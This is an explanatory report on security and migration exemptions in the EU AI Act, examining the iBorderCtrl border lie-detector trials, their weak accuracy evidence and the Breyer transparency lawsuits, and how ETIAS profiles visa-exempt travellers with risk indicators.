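# Security and migration exemptions in AI law: the EU border record and what it implies for more capable systems

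## What is a security exemption in an AI law?

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools. For example, an employer may not use a program to judge from a job applicant's face whether she is nervous or angry. The ban does not cover a border guard who uses a similar program to judge whether a traveller is lying. The Act classes AI lie detectors for border control as high-risk systems, which authorities may use if they meet certain duties and another law permits the use.

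An exemption is any rule that takes a use of AI out of an AI law or reduces the duties the law places on that use. A security exemption applies to AI used in the work of intelligence services, police forces, or border and asylum authorities.

The two rules in the example concern nearly the same technology. The current text of the Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A lie detector that analyses a face for signs of deceit fits that definition, but one that analyses only written answers does not, because text is not biometric data. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give lie detectors as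 an example of emotion recognition in law enforcement. But lie detectors also have their own entries in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. In Springlex's copy of the list, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), point 6 covers "polygraphs or similar tools" for police, and point 7 covers them for migration, asylum and border control.

The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but allows it at borders. The European Commission gives two reasons for the ban. The systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and there is an imbalance of power between employer and worker, or school and student. The first reason applies at a border as much as anywhere, and the second arguably applies more strongly there. Niovi Vavoula, a legal scholar writing in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's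 Borders* (2024), points out that the Act's preamble describes people in migration procedures as often vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions, and concludes that the Act should have banned all emotion recognition.

The ban covers only two kinds of relationship, though, and travellers fall outside both, so the gap is not necessarily a special favour to border guards. Customers fall outside the ban too. According to the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The naming of polygraphs in Annex III does look deliberate, since lawmakers foresaw police and border lie detectors and chose to regulate them.

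### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. It bans practices in the top tier, where the risk is unacceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of these, including social scoring and the scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, the second tier, are legal if they meet certain conditions. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images. The Act imposes no duties on everything else, though companies may sign up to voluntary codes.

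A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as some medical devices, or because its maker intends it for a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits, law enforcement, and migration. It lists programs that pick a person out of a crowd, but not those that only confirm that a traveller is who she claims to be.

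The duties for high-risk systems fall on providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It has to manage risks over the system's whole life, use suitable training data, test the system before release and document how it works. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a police force buys a risk-scoring tool from a company, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. The individual officer who uses the tool is neither. A force that builds the tool itself is both, so it has to meet both sets of duties and, to a large extent, check its own work.

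A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, which can do many kinds of task and on which others build systems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such chapter; Parliament and the member states' governments added it during negotiations. As a result, the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities, as Tristan Marcelin describes in *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note for members. A large language model and a visa-screening tool built on it therefore come under different chapters, and different companies are often responsible for them.

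In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and changed who supervises what.

### Four legal fields

The Act distinguishes four fields that people loosely call "security", a word they use for anything from counter-espionage to passport checks. How the Act treats a use depends largely on which field it belongs to.

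National security is the narrowest field, and it lies outside the Act. The Act does not define it, so the Commission's guidelines use a definition from the EU's Court of Justice, which refers to protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". The Court's examples are activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety and the running of the courts do not count as national security.

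Public security sounds similar to national security but falls within the Act's scope. The Act includes it in the definition of law enforcement, which covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences, and "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security". Law enforcement has its own heading in Annex III, and several of the Act's bans deal with it directly. A private body also counts as a law enforcement authority under the Act if national law entrusts it with police powers.

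Migration control does not depend on a crime or a suspect, and it applies even to a tourist seeking a visa. Annex III covers tools that assess whether a person entering the EU poses a security, irregular migration or health risk, tools that help examine asylum and visa applications, and tools that detect or identify people at borders. Vavoula observes that the Act bans no system specific to migration control. The Act also relaxes certain duties for migration and law enforcement together, and Vavoula objects that this extends the secrecy customary in policing to people who are not accused of anything.

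The Act can treat identical hardware and software in four different ways, depending on who runs it and why. One example is a camera over a harbour square that compares passing faces, live, with a watch list. If an intelligence service runs it solely to catch foreign spies, the Act does not apply. If the police run it to find pickpockets, they break a ban, but they may use it, on conditions, to find a kidnapped child. If a border authority runs it purely to identify people who have entered irregularly, the ban on police use does not cover it, but the camera is a high-risk system and other law must permit its use.

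The line between national security and public security is less clear than the example suggests. The Court's account of national security, which is outside the Act, includes terrorism, but the Act also lists terrorism among the grounds on which police may use live facial recognition. An agency that does both national security and police work could describe the same operation as either. Vogiatzoglou, also writing on Verfassungsblog, expects the distinction to be hard to draw in theory and in practice. The Commission is clear that the work of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, falls within the Act.

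### Six ways to exempt a use

Exclusion is the strongest form of exemption because it takes a use out of the law altogether. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

A law can instead ban a practice and then permit it in named cases. The police camera above falls under such an exception. Officers may use live facial recognition in public places to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects of serious offences. Unlike an exclusion, the exception has conditions. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, although in an emergency the police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

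Other duties apply to everyone, but less strictly to some authorities. When a high-risk system matches a face or a fingerprint to an identity, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities can skip this double check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's preamble justifies the double check by the serious consequences of a false match. It justifies the relaxation by the "specificities" of these areas, but Vavoula complains that it never explains what they are. A false match at a border can lead to detention or refusal of asylum.

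A secrecy exemption leaves a duty in place but hides the result from the public. Providers of most high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them, must register them in a public EU database. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 49*, police and migration systems go into a "secure non-public section" that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. These entries are also shorter. *Annex II*, a copy of the registration form from the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks in bold italics the details that police and migration authorities can leave out. According to Vavoula, these include the training data and the summary of the deployer's assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

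Some uses get more time to comply. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027. But AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, the shared databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing, have until the end of 2030 if they are in use before August 2027. Only the extension to 2030 is a security exemption, because the postponement to December 2027 helps a company that sells hiring software as much as it helps a border agency.

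Lastly, a law can assign a use to a different supervisor. Since the amendment, the AI Office, a Commission body, has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities remain responsible for certain systems provided by police and border authorities. This is the mildest of the six, and it may not be a relaxation at all, because the duties stay the same and a national body might understand police work better than an office in Brussels does. It might also be too close to the police, and we can't tell which from the text of the law.

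Several of these rules can apply to one system. The duties for a border tool may start late, and once they apply, its entry may be in the closed part of the register. Each rule might be defensible alone, but together they would make it harder to find out whether the tool works.

### Do exemptions show where oversight will fail?

An exemption is a feature of a legal text. Oversight fails in practice when a tool that does not work stays in use, when people it wrongly flags cannot find out why, or when nobody with the power to stop it looks. The question is whether we can use exemptions to predict where oversight will fail once the systems are far more capable than a lie detector.

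The Act's security exemptions depend on who uses a system and for what, and hardly at all on what the system can do. Suppose a border authority replaces its lie detector with an assistant, built on a large language model, that interviews travellers, compares their answers with other records and recommends whom to refuse. The assistant would be much more powerful and much harder to check, but its entry would still go into the same closed section of the register. If outsiders could not examine the lie detector, they would be no better able to examine the assistant.

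An exemption from one law doesn't exempt a system from others, and data protection law continues to apply alongside the AI Act. Listing a system in Annex III doesn't authorise its use, so a border authority still needs a separate legal basis to use a lie detector. Companies that provide general-purpose models also have their own duties, under the chapter of the Act whose rules depend on a model's capabilities.

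Other law does not necessarily fill the gap, so each case needs checking. Vavoula describes one where it may not. The EU is building a central repository that will produce statistics from its border and police databases and is likely to use AI tools. Data protection law does not cover the repository's data because they are anonymous, and the AI Act's duties may not apply to it until the end of 2030. On Vavoula's account, nobody would supervise those tools for several years. This is only a possible gap, because the argument depends on a forecast of what the repository will contain.

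Oversight can also fall behind where no security exemption exists. The high-risk duties depend in practice on technical standards, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties for all high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education as well as at the border. Exemptions are therefore useful as a predictor only if oversight fails more often, or more badly, where they apply than where they do not, and finding an exempt system that nobody checked is not enough to show this.

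## What did the lie detection trials at EU borders show?

The best-known attempt to detect lies automatically at the EU's borders was a research project called iBorderCtrl, which ran from September 2016 to August 2019. The project ended before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so neither the Act's duties nor its exemptions could affect it. The researchers built a program that interviewed travellers by webcam before their journey and judged from their faces whether they were lying.

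The EU paid the whole cost, which was €4,501,877.50 according to *iBorderCtrl*, a project profile by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. The 13 partners included police and border forces from Hungary, Latvia and Poland, Greece's Center for Security Studies, Leibniz University Hannover and several technology companies. Manchester Metropolitan University developed the lie detector.

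The project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, called for real-time lie detection while an officer interviewed the traveller at the border. The finished system interviewed travellers at home instead. The developers argued that this would take travellers a few minutes without lengthening the border check.

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. A traveller uploaded a picture of her passport to a website and answered questions from a computer-generated man in uniform. The website then gave her a QR code to show at the border. A guard there scanned the code, took her fingerprints and compared her passport with the image from the interview. His tablet displayed a score out of 100 for her honesty.

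### From a face to a risk score

The lie detector, Silent Talker, is older than iBorderCtrl; its inventors published it in 2006. It tracks "micro-gestures", movements as small as an eye going from fully open to half open, rather than the content of a traveller's answers. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system turns these movements into a score.

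Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, find the head and eyes in each frame of the video. Other components record the state of each feature, such as whether the left eye is closed or half closed. For each second of video, the system summarises 38 of these "channels" as a list of numbers. A final network converts each list into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

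The score for a whole answer, D, is the average over its n usable seconds, meaning those in which the camera can see the face and both eyes:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The answer counts as a lie if D is 0.05 or more, and as true if D is −0.05 or less. The system gives no verdict between those values. The developers chose the cut-offs by hand and planned to adjust them after the first pilot runs. An answer that scores 0.06 counts as a lie, the same as one that scores 0.9.

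A separate Risk Based Assessment Tool then combined the lie detector's output with other checks, such as document authentication and face matching, and with any available databases. According to the project's final report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the tool sorted travellers by risk to support the guard's decision. The Intercept reports that the system classed people it judged deceptive as "medium risk" or "high risk" depending on how many of their answers it marked as false. The partners have not published the risk tool's design, so outsiders can't tell how much a wrong lie score would have counted against an honest traveller.

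### The developers' accuracy test

O'Shea and colleagues trained and tested the detector on volunteers who packed a suitcase and then answered questions about it. The paper's abstract reports 30 volunteers, but its data table lists 32, of whom 17 lied and 15 told the truth. Each liar received a false name, a short life history and an invented relative in the EU. An accomplice of the researchers also put a forbidden item into a perfume box in the liar's case, either seeds, soap powder that stood for drugs, or a test tube that stood for a biohazard. Some of those with the test tube watched a video about turning disease into a weapon, which raised the emotional stakes. The truth-tellers kept their own identities and packed ordinary holiday items.

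All participants were asked 13 questions, including "What is your family name?" and "What is in your case?", with a still picture of a border guard as the interviewer. A researcher clicked from one question to the next.

In one test, the developers pooled the one-second samples from all the volunteers, trained networks on 70% of them, used 20% for validation and tested on the other 10%. The best network classified about 97% of the test samples correctly. But the same people appeared in both the training and test data, and each person belonged to only one group, so a network could do well largely by recognising the volunteers, without learning much about lying. The developers acknowledge that the overlap explains the high figures.

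In the more demanding test, the developers trained a network on 30 of the 32 volunteers and tested it on the remaining two, one liar and one truth-teller. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Average accuracy was 75.55% for truth-tellers and 73.66% for liars, which the paper's conclusion rounds to 75%. The 76% reported in the press, for example in Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers*, is probably the result for truth-tellers rounded up.

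The averages come from nine runs in which accuracy ranged from 38% to 100% for truth-tellers and from 10% to 100% for liars. With so few and such scattered results, a rough 95% confidence interval for liars is 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. For both groups together, the interval is about 60% to 89%, which is better than chance. The paper's stated aim was to test whether detection was "statistically greater than chance", but it reports no significance test for these runs.

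These percentages must be shares of the answers, or of the seconds of video, that the network classified correctly, because each run had only one liar and one truth-teller. The network classified more than half of the material correctly for seven of the nine liars and six of the nine truth-tellers, and exactly half for two more truth-tellers. The headline accuracy is therefore based on at most 18 people. It may also be too high, because the developers tuned the cut-offs on data from the same experiment.

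The sample was also unbalanced. Seven of the ten women in it were liars, compared with ten of the 22 men. *The politics of deceptive borders*, a critique of the project by two researchers at Cardiff University, reports that one of the 38 inputs was the person's gender (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2020). A network trained on this sample could therefore learn that women lie more, and the results are consistent with that. The only woman among the nine tested truth-tellers had the worst score in her group, 38%, while the network caught four of the five female liars with 100% accuracy and only one of the four male liars. These numbers are far too small to prove a bias, but they are a good reason to look for one in a larger trial. Only ten of the 32 volunteers were Asian or Arabic, and the rest were white Europeans, although the system was for travellers from outside the EU. O'Shea and colleagues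 warn that the imbalance in gender and ethnicity might have influenced the results.

### The field pilots

The pilots at the land borders of Hungary, Greece and Latvia should have been the larger trial. The final report on CORDIS describes two phases of "extensive piloting tests" in the three countries, in which border guards tried and evaluated the system. It calls the results for individual modules "very interesting and promising" but gives no accuracy figures.

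The most specific public evidence from the field is a single interview that a reporter for The Intercept took in 2019 before she crossed from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian officer told her that the result called for further checks, though nobody carried them out. Travellers did not usually learn their results, and she obtained hers only through a request under data protection law.

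She was a false positive, because she told the truth and the system flagged her as a liar. One case can't establish an error rate, but the system misjudged four of her 16 answers, or 25%, which is close to the 24.45% error rate its developers found for truth-tellers in the laboratory. If the laboratory rate was measured per answer, her result is what one should expect when the system works as its developers described.

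The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to the European Parliament, gives a different account of the trials. It says the project had reported that the tests mentioned in the media involved only its own staff. It also says iBorderCtrl "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". The reporter was not on the staff, and she had a copy of her result. The Commission may have meant that no result decided whether anyone could enter the EU, which would fit with the officer ignoring hers. Even so, the statement about staff, which the Commission was passing on from the project, is hard to reconcile with her case.

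The partners have never disclosed the results of the field tests, according to *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024), a peer-reviewed assessment of the lie detector. It is unclear whether they measured the error rate. Patrick Breyer, a politician who sued for the project's documents, writes in his dossier *iBorderCtrl* that the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted they did not. He cites two parliamentary answers, but the one from March 2020 contains no such admission and only promises public research reports later that year.

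Even less public evidence exists about other lie detectors tried at European borders. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik mention a British trial of facial and thermal analysis at immigration desks in 2011, when the United Kingdom was still in the EU, and a 2012 experiment in which the developers of AVATAR, an American interview kiosk, tested an early version with border guards from several EU countries. According to Lawfare, the kiosk combines thermal cameras and eye trackers with sensors that measure heartbeat and breathing from a distance. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found little information about either trial's results, so neither helps to establish whether such systems work.

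After iBorderCtrl, the EU funded TRESSPASS, which ran pilots at three border crossings. Breyer quotes the project as aiming to "assess the sincerity of the traveller and his statements". The project evaluated the pilots by comparing their results with its users' requirements and expectations.

### Why most flags would be wrong

If the detector correctly classified 76% of liars and 76% of honest travellers, a generous assumption given the test behind the figure, it would still flag mostly honest people. If 100,000 travellers took the interview and 1%, or 1,000, lied, the system would catch 760 liars and miss 240. It would also flag 24% of the 99,000 honest travellers, which is 23,760 people. Only about 3% of the 24,520 people flagged would be liars.

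This happens because honest travellers are so numerous that a modest error rate among them produces more flags than all the liars could. The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of travellers who lie in the first place, and nobody knows what it is. For 100,000 travellers and the same accuracy:

| Share who lie | Liars flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
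|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76 | 23,976 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 760 | 23,760 | 3% |
| 5% | 3,800 | 22,800 | 14% |
| 24% | 18,240 | 18,240 | 50% |

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik make the same calculation with the paper's exact figures and also find that about a quarter of travellers would have to be lying before half the flags were right. If only 1% lied, the detector would need to be 99% accurate for half its flags to be right.

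If a flag only leads to more questions, the detector could still help guards decide whom to question. If guards picked 24,520 of the travellers at random, they would find about 245 liars, and with the detector they would find 760. But they would have to question almost a quarter of all travellers, and the project was meant to make crossings faster. Guards would also have to treat a flag as a weak hint, which is all it is at a 1% base rate. Minkin and Brandner point to research suggesting that people defer to automated results because the results seem authoritative.

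### Do lies show on the face?

Lie detectors can work only if lying produces bodily signs that honesty does not. The best-known theory of facial signs comes from the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied recordings of proven liars frame by frame. He concluded that people can't control all their facial muscles when they feel a strong emotion, so a hidden feeling can appear briefly as a "micro-expression".

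Many psychologists disagree. Minkin and Brandner cite researchers who interpret micro-expressions as signs of suppressed emotion rather than deceit, and others who find that facial expressions vary with culture and situation. An honest traveller might well suppress fear or irritation at a border. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite a 2003 review of 158 possible cues to deception, which found most of them unreliable. One explanation is that liars and honest people both try to appear honest when a lot depends on the interview.

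Older devices have also had discouraging results. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the polygraph, which measures signals such as pulse and breathing, performs close to chance in rigorous experiments. They also cite the US National Research Council, which concluded in 2003 that the polygraph would flag too many innocent people in mass screening even if it worked as well as its sellers claimed. The British government spent £2.4 million testing voice analysis for benefit claims and decided it was not useful.

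O'Shea and colleagues agree that no single gesture reveals a lie, and they do not consider micro-expression studies persuasive evidence for border screening. But they argue that Silent Talker does not depend on any psychologist's theory about a particular gesture, because it learns from examples which combinations of many tiny movements over time accompany lies. They report 74% to 87% accuracy in the 2006 experiments, though Minkin and Brandner give 63% to 70% for the same study.

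The reply is reasonable on theory. Minkin and Brandner concede that an accurate detector could be worth using even if experts disagreed about why it worked. But without a theory, the case for the detector rests entirely on the accuracy tests. A network that learns from examples picks up any difference between liars and truth-tellers, whether or not it has to do with lying. In the suitcase experiment, every liar was reciting a biography she had just memorised, and the network may have learned to detect the recitation. A real smuggler travelling under her own name would have no false biography to recite. She may also be practised at lying, which can become habitual, as the sociologist Andrew Balmer points out in the University of Manchester's *The science behind the EU's creepy new border tech is totally flawed*.

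Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think the network probably overfitted, learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new people. The 86,586 samples came from only 32 volunteers, and seconds of video from one person closely resemble each other. This would explain why accuracy fell so far, and became so erratic, when the network was tested on new people. They also object that the camera recorded 30 frames a second, whereas researchers typically film micro-expressions at 200. This objection is weaker, because the developers say they measure something other than micro-expressions.

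Minkin and Brandner cite a review in which untrained people told lies from truth 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and a study in which trained parole officers managed 76.7%. On these figures, the detector does better than untrained people but no better than trained parole officers. This comparison is loose because the parole officers and the volunteers with suitcases faced different tasks, and no public test compares the detector with border guards.

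The developers expected more data to help. *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study that O'Shea also worked on, tested new machine learning methods. Communications of the ACM reports that the researchers used 40 truthful and 40 deceitful interviews, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. Tiny eye movements were the most useful signals, and accuracy started at 72%, which suggests the 2018 result was not pure luck. But the study comes from the same research group, and Breyer says the only published scientific assessments of the technology are by the university's researchers, who have patented it and sell it through a company. An independent test on real travellers would be much better evidence.

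### The Breyer judgments

Breyer, a German civil liberties activist who sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked the European Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. The agency had signed the grant agreement and received the partners' reports. It gave him partial access in January 2019, and he sued in March. Researchers at the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, had made a similar request and, according to The Intercept, received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out.

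The agency relied mainly on the exception that protects business interests. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), its report for the hearing, names this exception as the subject of the case. The reasons CPO Magazine quotes include the risk that competitors would copy the partners' know-how.

In December 2021, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled part of the agency's decision (case T-158/19). According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had failed to decide on Breyer's request for the documents about the project's authorisation. It had also wrongly withheld passages that were not commercial secrets, because they covered general questions that would arise with any system of this kind. The partners' own "confidential" label was not enough to justify withholding a document.

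The court let the public read some of the partners' views on lie detectors in general, but it allowed the agency to withhold their assessments of the legal and ethical implications of iBorderCtrl itself, along with the technical solutions. The court held that Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in the withheld material, partly because the funding rules already required the partners to publicise their results. The public items listed on CORDIS include a flyer, a report on communications and the project website. The court also made Breyer pay some of the agency's costs, because he had recovered the full text of a redacted document and put it online before the judgment.

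Breyer appealed. He no longer disputed that the documents contained commercial information, but he argued that secrecy should not prevail. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023 but found two errors in the General Court's reasoning, as the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains. The General Court was wrong to think that the right of EU institutions and governments to request project information satisfied the public's interest, because they must keep what they receive confidential. It also should not have rejected the argument about fundamental rights just because the partners had a duty to respect those rights, since the duty does not prove that they complied and the public may have an interest in checking. Neither error changed the outcome, because the judgment stood on other grounds.

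In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Breyer welcomes parts of the ruling. He reads it to mean that only the tools and technologies developed in a project can be trade secrets, that the project's results are not automatically secret, and that the public can request documents while the research is under way. De Bandt is more cautious and sees the ruling as a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest.

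Much of the file remains closed. Breyer's list of withheld material includes:

- the assessment of the system's false positives and false negatives, and the safeguards against them;
- the analysis of discrimination and stigmatisation;
- the technical description of the lie detector and the risk tool;
- the progress reports on risks that came up during the project.

These are largely the documents an outsider would need to judge whether the system was safe to use. The courts kept them closed under the ordinary exception for commercial confidentiality, without needing a security exemption. A company that sold hiring software to a public body could invoke the same exception. iBorderCtrl is therefore good evidence that outsiders may be unable to check a border system, but it does little to show that security exemptions are the cause.

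In passages that Breyer restored and quotes, iBorderCtrl's *Dissemination and communication plan* (2017) acknowledged that using the lie detector at borders would require "a statutory legal basis". The project partners planned to promote such legal reforms among members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. Breyer calls this lobbying with research money. Research projects often present their work to lawmakers, but here the public could not see the evidence lawmakers would have had to rely on.

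It is unclear whether the EU properly checked the science behind the project. According to Breyer, the Commission stated in 2019 that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed the "statistical significance" of the lie detector. But Breyer reports that the research agency admitted in court that it had never checked whether the project's aims and methods were scientifically sound. The reviewers may have examined what the agency did not, but the EU has refused to release their evaluation.

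## How are travellers scored for risk, and how often is the score wrong?

iBorderCtrl's developers tried to judge travellers from their faces. The systems that EU authorities already use, or plan to use soon, judge them from paperwork instead: an online form, a flight booking or a visa application. Most of these systems don't give the traveller a number. They produce "hits", meaning matches between a person's details and either a record in a database or a description of a risky type of traveller.

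The largest system in preparation is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU created in Regulation 2018/1240. People who need no visa for a short stay, such as Americans, Brazilians and Britons, will have to use it to apply for a travel authorisation before they set off. Software will either grant the authorisation at once or send the application to an official.

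ETIAS has not started operating, so it has no error rate yet. Police have been running checks on airline passengers for years, and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also used visa-screening tools for years. These systems give some idea of what to expect.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a 27-year-old waiter from São Paulo wants to spend two weeks in Lisbon. He fills in an online form with his name, date and place of birth, sex, nationality, parents' first names, passport details and address. He picks his level of education from four options and his job group from a list, and names Portugal as the first country he will visit. He must also disclose certain criminal convictions, stays in war zones and orders to leave a country. He gives no fingerprints, unlike a visa applicant, but the system records his IP address, which can reveal roughly where he is.

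ETIAS then compares his details with several databases. These include the EU's systems for borders, visas, asylum and police alerts, data from the EU police agency Europol, and two Interpol databases of suspect travel documents. The comparison would show, for example, that someone had reported his passport stolen, that a country had banned him from entering, or that he had overstayed on an earlier trip.

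It also checks him against a watchlist of people whom Europol or national authorities suspect of terrorism or other serious crimes, or think likely to commit them. A wrong or vague entry could flag many innocent people. The regulation therefore gives the authorities a tool to estimate how many more applications a new entry would send to manual review.

Lastly, the screening rules compare his age, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and job with a set of risk indicators. The database and watchlist checks look for him among particular people already recorded there. The screening rules can flag him even if no authority has ever heard of him, because he resembles travellers who caused problems in the past.

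If there is no hit and the waiter has nothing to disclose, ETIAS issues the authorisation without an official seeing the application. If there is a hit, the application goes to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, which has 12 hours to check whether the hit is correct. For a database hit, this means checking whether the waiter is the man in the record or only shares his name. If he is someone else, the unit deletes the hit, and ETIAS issues the authorisation if no other hits remain.

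The Central Unit's check is much less useful for a hit from the screening rules. Staff can confirm that an applicant fits a risk indicator, for example that the applicant is a 27-year-old Brazilian waiter, but they can't tell from this whether the applicant is harmless.

A national unit decides on the application. This is normally the unit of the country that supplied the data behind the hit. When the hit comes from a screening rule, no country supplied the data, so the application goes to the country the traveller will visit first, which here is Portugal. Its officials must refuse him if he is under an entry ban, or if the police alert system lists his passport as lost, stolen or invalid. Otherwise they assess the risk themselves. They may ask for more documents, which he must send within ten days, and in exceptional cases may interview him. If they still have some doubt but not enough to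 refuse him, they can authorise the trip and flag him for a further check at the border.

The regulation forbids officials to refuse anyone automatically because of a screening rule. They must assess each applicant individually and record their reasons. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, doubt that this will protect applicants much. The regulation doesn't require officials to base the assessment on facts about the person, and they may defer to the software, particularly when it agrees with what they already believe. For example, an official who shares the common suspicion of young men from poorer countries may take the software's result as confirmation.

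### What a refused applicant can find out

A refused applicant receives a standard form by email. The form gives a ground from a fixed list, such as "security risk" or "illegal immigration risk", and explains how to appeal. Officials must also fill in a box with the facts and reasoning behind the refusal. The waiter would have to appeal in Portugal, under Portuguese law, while living in Brazil.

The box improves on older forms. In a 2020 judgment about two refused visas, *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, the EU's Court of Justice held that ticking a ground on a list is not enough and that the applicant must learn the essence of the reasons. But Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that officials may still write nothing useful in the box. The authorities will keep the screening rules secret so that people can't adjust their answers to get around them, and the information that ETIAS must publish about itself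 doesn't have to mention profiling. The waiter may therefore never learn that a profile played a part in his refusal.

If ETIAS had confused him with another man, he could prove who he is and ask Frontex or the national unit to correct the data. They would have to reply within 30 days. A statistic about young Brazilian waiters is far harder to disprove, especially one he has never seen. He can show that he has a job and a return ticket, but he would have to guess that these were in doubt.

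Few travellers are likely to try. Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the Visa Information System, the EU's existing visa database, though Karaiskou and Vavoula note that it was still being rolled out for most of that time. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed about 570 visa applicants, and only 11% recalled getting information on the application form about how authorities would use their data. So a small number of complaints about ETIAS would be poor evidence that it makes few mistakes.

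The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board is an independent body that can only make recommendations. In November 2025, before the system's launch, it issued a note on the reasons officials should give for decisions, access to files, and what applicants should be told when a decision relies on profiling. Riehle (2025) reports in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* that national authorities and EU agencies were examining the note.

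### How statistics become risk indicators

Article 33 of the regulation, *The ETIAS screening rules*, divides the work between the European Commission and Frontex. The Commission first defines the security, migration and health risks in general terms. It uses:

- statistics from the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of border crossings, on groups with unusual rates of overstaying or of refusal at the border;
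- statistics from ETIAS on groups whose applications officials refuse unusually often;
- correlations between answers on the ETIAS form and later overstays or refusals;
- evidence from national governments about security threats, overstays and refusals;
- information about epidemics from governments and health agencies.

The Commission then specifies particular risks in a second legal act and must review them at least every six months. Frontex's Central Unit turns these risks into risk indicators, each a combination of traits that may include age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, education and job group. Before Frontex sets or changes an indicator, it must consult a Screening Board made up of the national units, Europol and Frontex.

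The law requires risk indicators to be targeted and proportionate. Frontex may not base an indicator solely on sex or age. It also may not use information that reveals a person's race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinions or several other protected traits, but neither rule lists nationality.

An indicator could satisfy the statistical test and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of all visitors overstay, but 6% of Brazilian waiters in their twenties do. A rate three times the average is surely unusual, and Frontex could turn it into an indicator. But 94 out of every 100 people it flagged would have gone home on time. This is the same base rate problem as with the lie detector, and here it would arise even if every figure were correct.

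Like the lie detector, the indicator could still help officials choose whom to check, because flagged applicants would be three times as likely to overstay as the average visitor. Consular officers have also long relied on their own ideas about who is likely to overstay, which are harder to audit than a written rule. But the indicator justifies little more than a closer look. Karaiskou and Vavoula object that it disadvantages people for what others like them did, without any theory of why the pattern should continue.

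The second item on the Commission's list is also a problem because ETIAS refusals become evidence for the rules that help to produce them. If the rules flag Brazilian waiters, officials will examine more of them closely and probably refuse more of them. Their higher refusal rate then counts as a reason to keep the indicator. Evaluators could catch this when they review indicators after use, as the regulation requires, if they compare flagged groups on something other than refusals.

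Overstays are a better measure because they don't depend on an official's opinion of the traveller. But the Entry/Exit System reports an overstay when the permitted time has passed and it has no record of an exit, so a traveller will look like an overstayer if a busy border post fails to register her departure. Systematic failures at particular airports could make the nationalities that use them look riskier than they are.

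The databases also contain ordinary mistakes. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the Agency for Fundamental Rights that found many inaccurate entries in the EU's visa and police alert systems, including misspelt names and wrong nationalities. Interpol's data have a different problem, because some governments have used its notices to pursue political opponents. An exile could trigger a hit because the state she fled has reported her, and the hit would count as correct once the Central Unit confirmed that she is the person in the record.

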